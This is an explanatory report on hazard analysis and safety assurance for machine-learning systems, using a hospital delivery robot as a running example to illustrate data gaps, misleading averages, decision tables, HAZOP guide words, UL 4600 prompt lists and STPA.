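*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) traces insufficiencies to uncertainty about the task and its surroundings, the data, and the model. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how these insufficiencies lead to harm. Limits in the data or the model's design create an insufficiency, a particular input exposes it, and the model gives a wrong output. If later processing does not catch the error, the system acts on it. Several causes can contribute to one such error, as with the missed patient on crutches.

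Harm may start with a *gap in the specification*. Burton points out that a requirement such as "detect people in the corridor" has to define what counts as a person, how far away and how hidden they can be, and how many errors in a row are tolerable. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. One of their remedies is to simplify the task so that the system detects every obstacle, human or not. This would also protect the robot from colliding with the hospital bed, although it would probably cause more needless stops.

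*Unrepresentative data* can make the problem worse. Suppose the team photographs corridors near the medical wards, where few people use crutches. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) gives a worked example for a British car that uses about 52,000 images of German traffic signs. The developers remove signs that do not occur in Britain, but the dataset still lacks British signs that do not occur in Germany.

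Labels can also *hide a distinction*. If the robot's labellers mark everybody as "person", nobody can count the people on crutches or test the detector on them separately. In Hawkins's example, warning signs for particular wild animals are rare in the data, so the developers merge them into one class to balance the dataset. The score for that class then doesn't show whether the model misses one kind of sign. This may do little harm if the car should respond to all of them in the same way, but a merged label is more dangerous when it covers people who differ in how easily they can avoid a robot. Burton and Herd add that labelling mistakes may affect some classes more than others.

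Even a well-built dataset can become outdated, leaving the detector with *inputs unlike the training data*. If the hospital opens a fracture clinic, the robot will encounter many more people on crutches. Developers can add a second program that flags unfamiliar inputs, but Burton and Herd note that it is hard to define "unfamiliar", or to show that the program works, when nobody can fully describe the normal inputs.

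The robot is supposed to call its remote assistant when the detector reports low confidence, but this safeguard fails if the detector reports high confidence and is wrong (*misplaced confidence*). Burton's criterion is that a confidence score should match the chance of being right, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Scores may meet this criterion on average and still be far off for people on crutches. If the detector misses a patient on crutches and reports with high confidence that the corridor is empty, the robot does not call, and the assistant never sees the patient.

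Finally, *errors can recur together*. Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain that a car can often make up for one missed frame by braking harder, but a detector that keeps missing an obstacle will cause a collision unless something else intervenes. Suppose the robot's detector misses people on crutches in 40% of frames, and the robot can stop in time if it detects the patient in any one of ten frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of missing her in all ten would be 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000. But she has the same unusual outline in every frame, and if that outline causes the errors, the chance could be as high as 40%. A second camera with the same model would probably miss her too, while a laser scanner might not.

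### What a 99% average conceals

Suppose the team tests the detector on 10,000 people, each in one image, and it finds 9,900 of them. Its recall, the share of people it detects, is 99%. A colleague then goes through the images and notes who is on crutches.

| Group | People | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| On crutches | 100 | 40 | 60.0% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 60 | 99.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99.0% |

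The detector misses people on crutches about 66 times as often as everyone else. The average hides this because each group counts only in proportion to its size:

0.01 × 60.0% + 0.99 × 99.4% ≈ 99.0%

If the detector missed every person on crutches, its overall recall would still be 98.4%. Overall recall also gives the developers little reason to work on the misses among people on crutches. Cutting those from 40 to 10 would raise it as much as halving the misses among everyone else, for whom the developers have far more training images.

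The average also depends on the mix of people in the test. Burton's condition for acceptable safety weights each input by how likely it is in operation, whereas a simple test score counts every image equally. If the hospital moves the robot to a corridor beside the fracture clinic, where 20% of people use crutches, the same detector will have an overall recall of about 91.5%. Nobody knows the exact mix in advance, and it is much harder to estimate for a car in city traffic than for a robot in one corridor.

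Overall recall also weights every miss equally, although the people this detector misses most are among those least able to avoid the robot.

Burton's suggestions include requirements that limit successive errors and keep error rates even across classes. These would expose the problem, but only if somebody had thought to look for crutches. Small groups also give uncertain figures. If the test had included only ten people on crutches and the detector had missed four, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%. To narrow that range, the team would have to deliberately collect more images of people on crutches.

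### Fault trees with deficiencies

A team also needs to see how an insufficiency combines with ordinary failures. Engineers have long analyzed failures with fault trees, which put a hazard at the top and the events that could cause it below, joined by "and" or "or". In a component fault tree, each part of the system has its own small tree, and engineers connect these trees along the paths by which failures spread between parts.

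*PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) applied the method to a self-driving toy vehicle. A person steers it by remote control, but it can override the commands and brake for obstacles. It combines distance sensors with a camera and a learned object detector. In Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, the trees also contain "deficiencies", each combining an insufficiency with its triggering conditions. The analysis covered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop.

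For the hospital robot, the top event might be that it gets too close to a person to stop in time. Below it, the tree would show brake failure, a frozen camera image, and the deficiency "detector misses a person on crutches". The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard. If the deficiency is enough by itself, no other safeguard protects the patient from the detector's mistake.

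The tree helps a team find missing safeguards for a hazard, but someone must first identify that hazard. Zeller acknowledges that this remains very challenging for systems that operate in an open world, and reports that there is not yet a way to quantify deficiencies. A motor's failure rate can come from service records, whereas the rate for a deficiency depends on how often its triggering conditions occur. Multiplying the rates for two sensors would also give far too low a figure if both tend to miss the same people. The rover example shows that the method is feasible, but not that it finds more causes than other methods do.

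### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 applies to driving functions in general. In December 2024, ISO published a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It covers inadequate outputs from AI components as well as hardware and systematic errors in them. By February 2026, ISO had marked it for revision.

In Hawkins's worked example, developers must trace each safety requirement on the AI system to a requirement from the wider vehicle, an assumption or critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. They must also analyse the dataset for shortcomings that could lead to a breach of these requirements, and specify how to prevent or mitigate those shortcomings. For the robot, this analysis could have prompted someone to check who was missing from the photographs.

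The AI system's developers must also tell the people responsible for the whole vehicle if the system meets its safety requirements for only some of its possible inputs. The robot's detector team would have to report the 60% recall for people on crutches. The robot's designers, who might otherwise see only the 99% figure, could then add a sensor or lower the speed.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, as in AMLAS, the requirements on the learned component still come largely from a safety analysis of the whole system. In Hawkins's example, that analysis follows ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 gives developers more ways to find the causes of hazards inside a learned component, but it does not replace the search for hazards in the vehicle as a whole.

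### Driving systems that take instructions

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written or spoken language into driving actions. These models have the same insufficiencies as other learned components. *When and How Severely* (2026), for example, examines how they respond to sensor noise and finds that a single noise limit for all conditions was stricter than necessary in four of six scenarios. It also notes that two kinds of disturbance can cause the same average error in the planned path but carry different risks, if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones.

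The hazards specific to driving systems that take passengers' instructions come from those instructions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that reverses when a passenger tells it to, without properly checking what is behind it. Instructions to turn, speed up or overtake can be dangerous in the same way. In each case, the car may have interpreted the instruction correctly and done what the passenger asked.

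Yu and colleagues analysed SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator using a camera. They listed five functions, one of which is rejecting dangerous instructions, and combined them with nine driving situations such as changing lanes, stopping and reversing. Listing refusal as a function was useful because their method starts from malfunctions, and a car that obeyed a dangerous instruction would otherwise appear to be working correctly. They also recorded what should happen when an instruction is safe, because the same words can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

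The study produced a structure for a safety case but did not measure how often SimLingo follows dangerous instructions. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work, along with conflicts between instructions and what the system detects. Those conflicts may be among the harder problems, because a car can reject an instruction to reverse towards a person only if it has detected them. The hospital robot has the same difficulty with its remote assistant. If the robot stays stopped whenever its detector reports someone ahead, the assistant cannot correct a false detection, and the rule does not protect a patient the detector has missed.

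## How are hazardous scenarios derived from the operating domain and the system's decisions?

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) divide the safety analysis of the whole system into eight stages in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, York's companion to AMLAS. In the first stage, the team defines where the system will operate and what may happen there. In the second, it works out which of the system's decisions could be dangerous in those situations.

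According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, written by the York group behind SACE, brainstorms and checklists are often enough when a robot takes over a well-understood task in a closed environment. Open environments and new behaviour call for more guidance. For example, anyone can walk into a hospital corridor, and a porter can handle most surprises there without instructions, but a robot has only the responses its developers gave it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore look for hazards in both the system's surroundings and its decisions. They assume that the team analyses conventional hazards, such as brake failure, alongside this work.

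### Defining the operating domain

The team first records which tasks the system performs by itself. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, an office delivery robot depends on a person to load its packages safely. The hospital robot also relies on staff for loading and shares some decisions with the remote assistant.

Next, the team describes the operating domain. For the hospital robot, this covers the floors, doors, lighting, people and equipment in the ground-floor corridors. A narrower domain leaves fewer scenarios to analyse, but real conditions may fall outside it. For example, the robot's domain specifies dry floors, but cleaners mop hospital corridors. The team has to either add wet floors to the domain or decide how the robot will recognise a wet floor and what it should do then. SACE has a separate stage for operation outside the domain.

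Deciding how much detail to include in the description of the operating domain is difficult. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose domain lists "doors". A laser sensor may not detect a translucent door, so the entry has to include the door's material. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they list children and adults separately, because a single entry for "people" could hide differences that affect safety. For the same reason, the hospital team needs a separate entry for patients on crutches.

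Every distinction multiplies the number of combinations to consider at each decision. Five kinds of people, three postures, four kinds of lighting and two floor surfaces give 120 combinations, and adding six colours of clothing raises the number to 720. Hawkins and colleagues warn that too much detail makes the analysis intractable, and they expect teams to revise the level of detail as they learn more.

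They give no rule for when to split an element. A reasonable one would be to split it only if the difference could change what the sensors detect, what the robot should do, or how badly somebody could be hurt. How well this rule works depends on the team's knowledge of the design and its sensors. For example, a door's material may become important only when the team adds a laser scanner, and somebody has to know that lasers can pass through glass to recognize this.

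### Encounters outside the robot's job

The domain also has to include people and things that have nothing to do with deliveries. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) describe how they overlooked such things when they analysed a design for a robot waiter in six sessions in 2011. They went through the robot's tasks, such as picking up a drink, and used prompts called guide words, such as "omission" and "late", to suggest how each task could go wrong. They found a wide range of internal errors, but the only surroundings they identified were those the waiter's job involved.

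*Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Harper and Caleb-Solly, 2021) separates mission tasks, which a robot performs to do its job, from non-mission tasks, which it needs to keep itself and others safe in its surroundings. In its example of a café robot, serving a customer is a *mission interaction*, while *non-mission interactions* include those with holes in the floor, guide dogs, and children who are not ordering anything. For a hospital robot, delivering lunch to a ward nurse is a mission interaction, and a child climbing onto the cart is a non-mission one.

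Non-mission interactions, such as children climbing on a delivery robot, are easy to overlook because designers usually work out a machine's tasks from its purpose. This mattered less with older machines, since an operator dealt with surprises or a barrier prevented them. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which runs automatically but has physical barriers that limit people's access to the tracks. The hospital cannot fence off its corridors in the same way.

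Dogramadzi and colleagues propose surveying the surroundings before analysing the robot's internal failures. Analysts go through background features such as floors and lighting, then obstacles and simple objects, then people, animals and other machines. A student who tried this for a guide robot in a care home listed full-height mirrors, saloon doors, marbles on the floor, stretchers, and children playing with the robot. Most of these could also be found in a hospital. A mirror at a bend in the corridor might make the detector report a reflection as a person.

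There is some evidence that such surveys help. Bolbot (2022), in *A method to identify and rank objects and hazardous interactions*, applied one to an autonomous ship and found items missing from ship-tracking data. But the student compiled the care-home list without visiting a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues did not measure how many hazards the survey added. Harper and Caleb-Solly hope a survey can eventually show that a team has considered every category of thing in the surroundings, though they do not expect it to show that the team has listed every instance.

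### From scenarios to decision points

After defining the operating domain, the team writes operating scenarios. Each describes what the robot is doing, the fixed surroundings, and how people and objects move over time. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a robot and a person approach the same right-angled corner from opposite directions. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1.3 Defining operating scenarios*, a team can rarely, if ever, define all the scenarios, so it should write down its assumptions. People with different kinds of experience then review the scenarios, which the team can also compare with records from robots already in service.

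In the second stage of SACE, the team first breaks each scenario into steps. A lunch delivery might start when a kitchen worker releases the loaded robot and end when the robot reaches the ward. Some steps are *understanding points*, where the robot must answer a yes-or-no question such as "is somebody in the path?" Others are *decision points*, where it must choose an action, such as slowing down. The team then marks the steps that involve something in the operating domain.

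The two kinds of step are easy to confuse. The Waymo car in Austin had reached an understanding point when it sent its remote assistant the prompt about the school bus's signals. Whether to drive past the bus was a separate decision. McDermid and colleagues describe a York method for each kind of step, one for errors in the system's model of its surroundings and one for decisions that would be undesirable even if that model were perfect.

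### A decision table for the hospital robot

At each decision point, the team lists the possible states of the surroundings, the system's possible belief states, and its options. *Belief state* is SACE's term for what the system has registered about its surroundings, whether or not it is true. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) applies this analysis to small delivery robots in a three-storey university building.

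Suppose the hospital robot is carrying lunches along the main corridor at walking pace, and the team is analysing how it responds to whether a person is in its path. A person is either there or not, the robot has either detected a person or not, and it has four options for responding. The table of combinations therefore has 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 rows.

| Row | Person in path? | Belief state | Decision | Outcome |
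|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Person | Continue at walking pace | Collision |
| 2 | Yes | Person | Continue slowly | Collision, probably less severe |
| 3 | Yes | Person | Change path | Safe if the space alongside is clear |
| 4 | Yes | Person | Stop and wait | No collision, but the robot may block the corridor |
| 5 | Yes | Nobody | Continue at walking pace | Collision |
| 6 | Yes | Nobody | Continue slowly | Collision, probably less severe |
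| 7 | Yes | Nobody | Change path | Safe only by luck, as the robot turns for some other reason |
| 8 | Yes | Nobody | Stop and wait | No collision yet, but the robot may block the corridor or set off again into the person |
| 9 | No | Person | Continue at walking pace | Safe this time, but the decision was wrong |
| 10 | No | Person | Continue slowly | Safe this time, but the decision was wrong |
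| 11 | No | Person | Change path | Needless turn, which may bring the robot into somebody else's way |
| 12 | No | Person | Stop and wait | Needless stop; somebody behind may run into the robot, or it may block the corridor |
| 13 | No | Nobody | Continue at walking pace | Safe and correct |
| 14 | No | Nobody | Continue slowly | Safe but inefficient |
| 15 | No | Nobody | Change path | Needless turn, with the same danger as in row 11 |
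| 16 | No | Nobody | Stop and wait | Needless stop, with the same dangers as in row 12 |

In row 5, the detector misses the patient on crutches, which is the hazard most people would think of first. In row 1, the detector works but the robot still drives into the patient, perhaps because a programmer assumed that people would step aside. Tests of the detector alone would not expose this hazard, however many images they included. Hawkins and colleagues describe a similar hazard in an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but leaves the infusion rate unchanged.

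Rows 4, 8, 12 and 16 matter because stopping can be dangerous, although people tend to think of it as safe. If the robot stops in a narrow part of the corridor, a resuscitation team may not get past. If it stops suddenly, a porter pushing a bed behind it may run into it. Osborne and colleagues mark a sudden stop after a false detection as potentially unsafe. In row 16, the robot has perceived its surroundings correctly, so a better detector would not help. The cause might be an overcautious rule or a mistaken command from the assistant.

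In rows 9 and 10, the robot detects a person who isn't there and keeps going. Nobody gets hurt, but the same decision would cause a collision if the person were there. Osborne and colleagues record comparable rows as safe but dependent on a bug in path planning, which gives the team a reason to investigate them.

The entry in row 7 depends on how the team words the options. Hawkins and colleagues mark their version of the row "not possible", because a robot cannot steer to avoid an object it has not registered. In a similar table about blind corners, Osborne and colleagues count taking an alternative route as safe, even though the decision is based on a false understanding. The hospital team should keep the row, since the robot might turn for another reason and miss the patient by chance.

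The team cannot determine the outcomes of changing path without knowing whether somebody is alongside the robot. Adding that as a second yes-or-no element doubles the number of real states and the number of belief states, so the table grows to 64 rows. With five such elements, it would have 4,096 rows. Osborne and colleagues therefore include only elements that are relevant to the decision. For a shuttle about to enter a roundabout, a cyclist coming from the right is relevant, but a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind is not.

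The team can also record how severe each outcome would be and what could make it worse. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a collision with a robot might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and that a wet floor could make the robot hit somebody harder because its wheels slip.

### Recording and checking the hazardous scenarios

In SACE, a hazardous scenario consists of an operating scenario, one or more relevant states of the surroundings, and a decision. Three hazardous scenarios for the robot would look like this.

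| Operating scenario | State of the surroundings | Decision | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is carrying lunches along the main corridor | A person is standing in its path | It continues at walking pace | 1 and 5 |
| The robot is carrying lunches along the main corridor | A person is standing in its path | It stops and waits | 4 and 8 |
| The robot is carrying lunches along the main corridor | Nobody is in its path | It stops and waits | 12 and 16 |

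Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief state out of the hazardous scenario because they treat it as a possible cause. Without it, the 16 rows reduce to eight combinations of surroundings and decision. This helps the team write requirements that apply whatever the cause, such as "the robot must not continue at walking pace towards a person in its path". But the team still needs the full table to choose a remedy, since row 1 requires a change to the planning software and row 5 requires a better detector or another sensor.

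The team then validates the list by checking that the analysis covered all the relevant people, objects and decision points, and that each scenario is specific enough to lead to a safety requirement. An independent expert can review the list and the reasoning behind it, or the team can simulate the scenarios to look for outcomes it missed. The results become evidence in the safety case.

For the university robots, Osborne and colleagues derived 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's management system. For example, a robot must slow to 0.25 metres per second when approaching a blind corner. They used guide words only at the points that could contribute to a hazardous decision. For comparison, they also applied guide words to every point in their diagrams of the robots' tasks, which took 834 lines of analysis and added no requirements for the robots.

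The result is good evidence that the decision table saves work, at least for simple robots in a building that their operators can largely control. It is much weaker evidence that the table finds all the hazards, because both analyses used the same diagrams and were unlikely to reveal anything the diagrams left out.

### Hazards that the table misses

Osborne and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may miss critical interactions if the operating domain leaves out a key element. If the hospital team forgets that nurses park drip stands in the corridor, no row will include one. Similarly, a table for the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian could have included a row in which somebody is under the car, the software has not registered them, and the car pulls over. But the analysts would have needed to list the space under the car as a place where a person might be.

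Yes-or-no states also hide partial or mistaken recognition. In a table like the robot's, the Uber crash in Tempe would fall under a correct belief state because the software had detected the woman, even though it never determined what she was or where she was going. The hospital robot might detect a patient but judge her to be farther away than she is, or detect her in only some of the frames. The team could add a belief state for "person in the wrong place", which would add four rows to the table, or leave such errors to the separate York analysis of understanding, which McDermid and colleagues describe as covering sensor limits and the characteristics of machine-learning models.

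The table also treats each decision separately, so it can miss a hazard that builds up over several decisions. Suppose the robot stops for an unsteady patient, as in row 4. She moves to its side and leans on the cart to rest. After half a minute, the robot calls the remote assistant, who sees an empty corridor through the forward-facing camera. The assistant tells the robot to go on, and the patient falls. This last decision matches row 13, "safe and correct", because nobody is in the path, the robot has registered nobody, and it continues.

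Osborne and colleagues leave consecutive decisions to future work. Until there is a better method, the hospital team could go through each complete scenario again after filling in the tables and ask what people nearby are likely to do after each stop or turn.

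## How do guide words and control diagrams bring out less obvious hazards?

A team can use a decision table to work out which of the hospital robot's choices would be dangerous. The team still has to find out what could lead the robot to make those choices, and what could go wrong in its interactions with people. Engineers had general methods for this before today's learned components existed, and researchers have adapted several of them.

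The usual baseline is *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA). Analysts list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and work out the consequences. For example, the robot's camera might freeze on a picture of an empty corridor. The detector would keep reporting that the corridor was empty, and the robot would drive into the next person in its path. The team could add a check that stops the robot when several frames in a row are identical. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, place FMEA late in development, when engineers can examine individual components such as sensors. FMEA can also provide evidence that parts fail no more dangerously than earlier analyses assumed.

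FMEA gives little help with a learned detector, which can miss a person without malfunctioning. Analysts can list "reports a wrong result" as a failure mode, but the method doesn't prompt them to ask which wrong results are possible.

### Guide words

A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) adds such prompts. The chemical industry developed it to analyse flows through pipework. Analysts take one flow at a time, choose an attribute such as volume or pressure, and combine it with each guide word on a fixed list, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For "reverse", they ask what a reversed flow would mean in that pipe, what could cause it and what would happen next.

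People asked what could go wrong tend to name failures they have seen before, and few would suggest that a liquid might flow backwards. Guide words lead them to consider that possibility. Because the question is part of the procedure, nobody has to defend it as realistic. This might have helped at Cruise, where staff dismissed some scenarios as unrealistic.

Molloy and McDermid adapted the method to perception. An earlier version for computer systems had a shorter list of guide words and was based on the implicit assumption that data flows carry simple values, such as a single number. Camera images are much richer, so Molloy and McDermid went back to the original words and reinterpreted them. They dropped "before" and "after" because they were interested in what ends up in the system's model of its surroundings, not the order in which it got there. They added "intermittent". The hospital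 robot examples below are invented.

| Guide word | Error in perception | Hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| No | Misses something relevant | Misses a child behind a linen trolley |
| Part of | Recognises only part of something | Registers a patient in a wheelchair but not the plastered leg sticking out in front |
| As well as | Reports something that is not there | Reports a coat on a hook as a person |
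| Other than | Puts something in the wrong class | Takes an occupied wheelchair for an empty one |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | Reports a person on the left as being on the right, and the robot steers towards them |
| Early | Reports something sooner than necessary | Slows down for somebody at the far end of the corridor |
| Late | Reports something too late for a safe response | Reports a patient only when she is a metre away |
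| Intermittent | Reports something in some images and not in others | Detects a patient, loses her and detects her again |

"More" means several false reports at once, and "less" means several misses at once. Molloy and McDermid admit that some of the guide words overlap and that teams may learn from experience which ones they can drop.

The last row leads to a hazard that the hospital team might not have thought of. The robot starts to move whenever the detector loses the patient and stops when the detector finds her again, so it keeps lurching towards her. Because it never stands still for half a minute, it never calls the remote assistant, which is the safeguard meant for such situations.

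Something similar contributed to the death in Tempe in 2018. Uber's software kept changing its classification of the woman with the bicycle and discarded the record of her movement each time. It once predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. Molloy and McDermid put this under "intermittent". They also put the crash under "late", saying that the software identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, so "other than" fits at least as well. The choice of guide word matters little as long as one of them leads the team to consider the case.

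To judge whether a deviation is dangerous, analysts need to know how the rest of the system will respond to it, and in what traffic. A Tesla once displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which Molloy and McDermid consider unlikely to cause harm because the false image would disappear as the car drove on. Another misidentified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could cause a rear-end collision if the car slowed down for it. Molloy and McDermid first identify hazards by analysing the whole vehicle, then apply the guide words to one driving scenario at a time to find causes of those hazards.

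In Molloy and McDermid's worked example, a lane-centring function has to recognise the area on which the car can drive. The guide word "as well as" suggests that the function might also accept something besides the carriageway, such as the hard shoulder on a motorway, or a cycle lane or the pavement in a town. In a second example, on cruise control, the guide word "reverse" is applied to the distance of the car ahead. This gives an impossible result, since a forward-facing sensor cannot detect a vehicle behind it. The resulting requirement, to detect and reject impossible values, is worth writing down even though it sounds obvious. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths at least partly because it did not respond to such values.

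They expect the objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway, and reply that such faults keep turning up in cars on the road. Those faults show that designers miss things, but not that a HAZOP would have caught them, and the worked tables give some reason for doubt. Nearly every row lists the same few causes, such as "incorrect interpretation of camera data", which would not help anyone decide which images to collect. People can also answer a good question wrongly. A supplementary table on emergency braking reverses two effects, predicting that a car will brake too early if it overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and too late if it underestimates it. A team that copied the table would treat overestimation, the more dangerous error, as a mere annoyance to the driver.

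### Guide words for the image itself

To find out which images cause trouble, analysts have to look at how an image is formed. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in general. They preferred HAZOP to FMEA because it works when analysts initially know little about the system, and because guide words are good at prompting ideas. They followed the light from its source through the air or another medium to the objects, then through the lens and electronics to the algorithm. This gave seven "locations", which they described with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the medium or the texture of an object. They used seven standard guide words and added ten for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "spatial periodic".

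The 52 parameters and 17 guide words make 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on them for a year. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, and the experts produced a public list of 947 entries. One entry combines "close" with reflectance. A reflecting object is nearer than expected, and the algorithm mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. Another combines "spatial periodic" with the positions of objects. If similar objects stand in a regular pattern, the algorithm may confuse one with another, as the hospital robot might with a row of identical wheelchairs.

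Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, in which an algorithm estimates distances by comparing the pictures from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the entries relevant to the task and searched three widely used test datasets for them. The dataset with the most, a set of street scenes, contained 76, about a quarter, and the other two contained 57 and 34. An algorithm could thus do well on a standard test that omits most of the listed difficulties.

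The experts then outlined the image areas where a hazard occurred, and Zendel and colleagues compared the errors there with those in the whole image. All six algorithms did worse in the outlined areas of all three datasets, usually with 1.5 to 2 times the error rate. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference.

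The experiment is good evidence that algorithms struggle with the listed hazards. It is weaker evidence that the guide words helped find them, since the same experts might have named many of them, such as surfaces without texture, from experience alone. The comparison also covers only hazards that occurred in the datasets, which are probably the more common ones. According to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, the list later grew to more than 1,000 entries and became the basis for WildDash, a new dataset of road scenes.

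*Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, 2023), a follow-up, applied HAZOP to a camera and a laser scanner together. It found that many risk factors for cameras, such as transparent and reflecting surfaces, are also associated with poorer laser data. If the hospital team added a scanner because the camera misses people, it may help with a patient whose outline is unusual, but it could fail together with the camera at a glass door.

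### Lists of past omissions

Most teams cannot have nine experts work for a year on each product. Molloy and McDermid point to civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of the known hazards of standard functions and extend them when a design is new. For example, the landing gear wheels on many large airliners swivel freely, but the Airbus A380 actively steers its landing gear, so it can land with its wheels pointing the wrong way. Engineers can add this hazard to the list.

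For self-driving vehicles, the main collection of this sort is UL 4600, a standard for judging safety cases, now in its third edition as UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The team has to keep a hazard log, but UL accepts any reasonable way of compiling the list of hazards. Most of the standard consists of *prompts*, which are conditions, risks and pitfalls to think about. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes a description of the standard as a list of all the "Did you think of that?" things. According to the scope text reproduced by GlobalSpec, the team has to consider each prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable despite it, but the vehicle does not have to cope with every one.

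Such a list is useful because it records what other people once forgot. Koopman, who led the drafting, calls the standard a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned" in a press release from UL Standards & Engagement. A company that has never had an accident can learn from those of its competitors, and the knowledge stays when experienced engineers leave. After the Cruise crash, for instance, anyone who keeps a prompt list can add a question about whether a person might be under the vehicle when it sets off. A team using guide words would reach that question only if it applied them to the right function and thought of that possibility at the time.

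The list covers only what people have already thought of. It could not have included a prompt about a feature that makes way for buses before somebody thought of such a feature. UL states that its requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient and that its lists are not exhaustive, and it expects design teams to add their own items. A team under time pressure may still stop at the last prompt, especially if an assessor checks the answers against the list. Because UL wrote the standard for vehicles, the hospital team would do better to start a list from the hospital's own records of falls, collisions with beds and blocked corridors.

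### STPA on one command

Analysts apply guide words to one function or data flow at a time, whereas Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the relations between the parts of the system. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed STPA on the view that accidents are a problem of control, in which a person or component gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances or fails to give one that is needed. People count as parts of the system, as software does. The analysis has four steps, and some versions add a fifth, writing requirements. The four steps below apply it to the command "resume travel", which the remote assistant can send when the hospital robot has stopped and asked for help.

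The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent. For the robot, these might be an injury to a person and a delay to emergency treatment. Two hazards could lead to them: the robot moves when somebody is too close for it to stop in time (H1), and the robot blocks a resuscitation team (H2).

Next, the team draws a control diagram showing who controls what, with an arrow for each command and each piece of feedback. The table below shows the robot's diagram.

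| From | To | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Robot's software | Commands to wait, turn back or resume travel |
| Robot's software | Wheels and brakes | Commands for speed and direction |
| Camera and detector | Robot's software | Feedback on people's positions, with a confidence score |
| Robot's software | Remote assistant | Call for help and camera picture |
| Staff in the corridor | Robot's software | Request to clear the way |

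The diagram can already expose a gap, since no arrow runs from the staff in the corridor to the assistant. A nurse standing next to the robot may see a patient who is out of the camera's view, but she has no way to tell the assistant who is about to set the robot moving.

The team then identifies unsafe control actions by asking in which situations the command would lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways.

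| Way | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The assistant does not send "resume travel" while the robot is blocking the resuscitation team's route | H2 |
| Given | The assistant sends "resume travel" while a patient is sitting on the floor below the camera's view | H1 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant sends "resume travel" when the porter has passed but the bed behind him has not | H1 |
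| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The command lapses while the robot is in a fire door, or is still in force when the robot meets somebody else | H2 or H1 |

The second row also covers an assistant who misreads the picture, as the Waymo assistant in Austin may have done.

Finally, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain why the assistant might take each unsafe control action or why a correct command might have the wrong effect.

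A command can create a hazard by staying in force too long. Suppose the robot comes to a life-sized poster of a smiling nurse. The detector reports a possible person with low confidence, so the robot stops and calls the assistant, who sees that it is a poster and sends "resume travel". To get past the poster, the software has to ignore low-confidence detections for a while, and a programmer has set this exemption to last until the next delivery stop. Thirty metres further on, a patient is standing half hidden behind a linen trolley. The detector again reports a possible person with low confidence, but the robot drives on because the exemption is still in force.

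An FMEA would not normally list this hazard, because nothing failed. The camera and the network worked, the detector's uncertainty was justified both times, and the assistant gave the correct answer without delay. The programmer's rule also worked as intended. The danger arose because the assistant's answer referred only to the poster, but the software applied it to the rest of the corridor. Nothing on the assistant's screen showed that the exemption was still active.

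The team can derive requirements from this scenario. The exemption should apply to one object in one place and end when the robot has passed it, and any new low-confidence detection should lead to a new call. But more calls could create another hazard, because an assistant who gets forty calls about posters in a shift may start to approve them without looking. The team has to include this hazard in the analysis, and may conclude that the hospital should take down the posters.

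A HAZOP could have found the same hazard if someone had listed the exemption's duration as a parameter and applied "more" to it. A thorough FMEA might also have found it if the analysts had treated the rule as a part that could fail. In STPA, analysts ask about duration for every command that stays in force for a time, so finding the hazard depends less on someone having the right idea. The next section covers comparative studies of whether STPA finds more hazards than other methods in practice.

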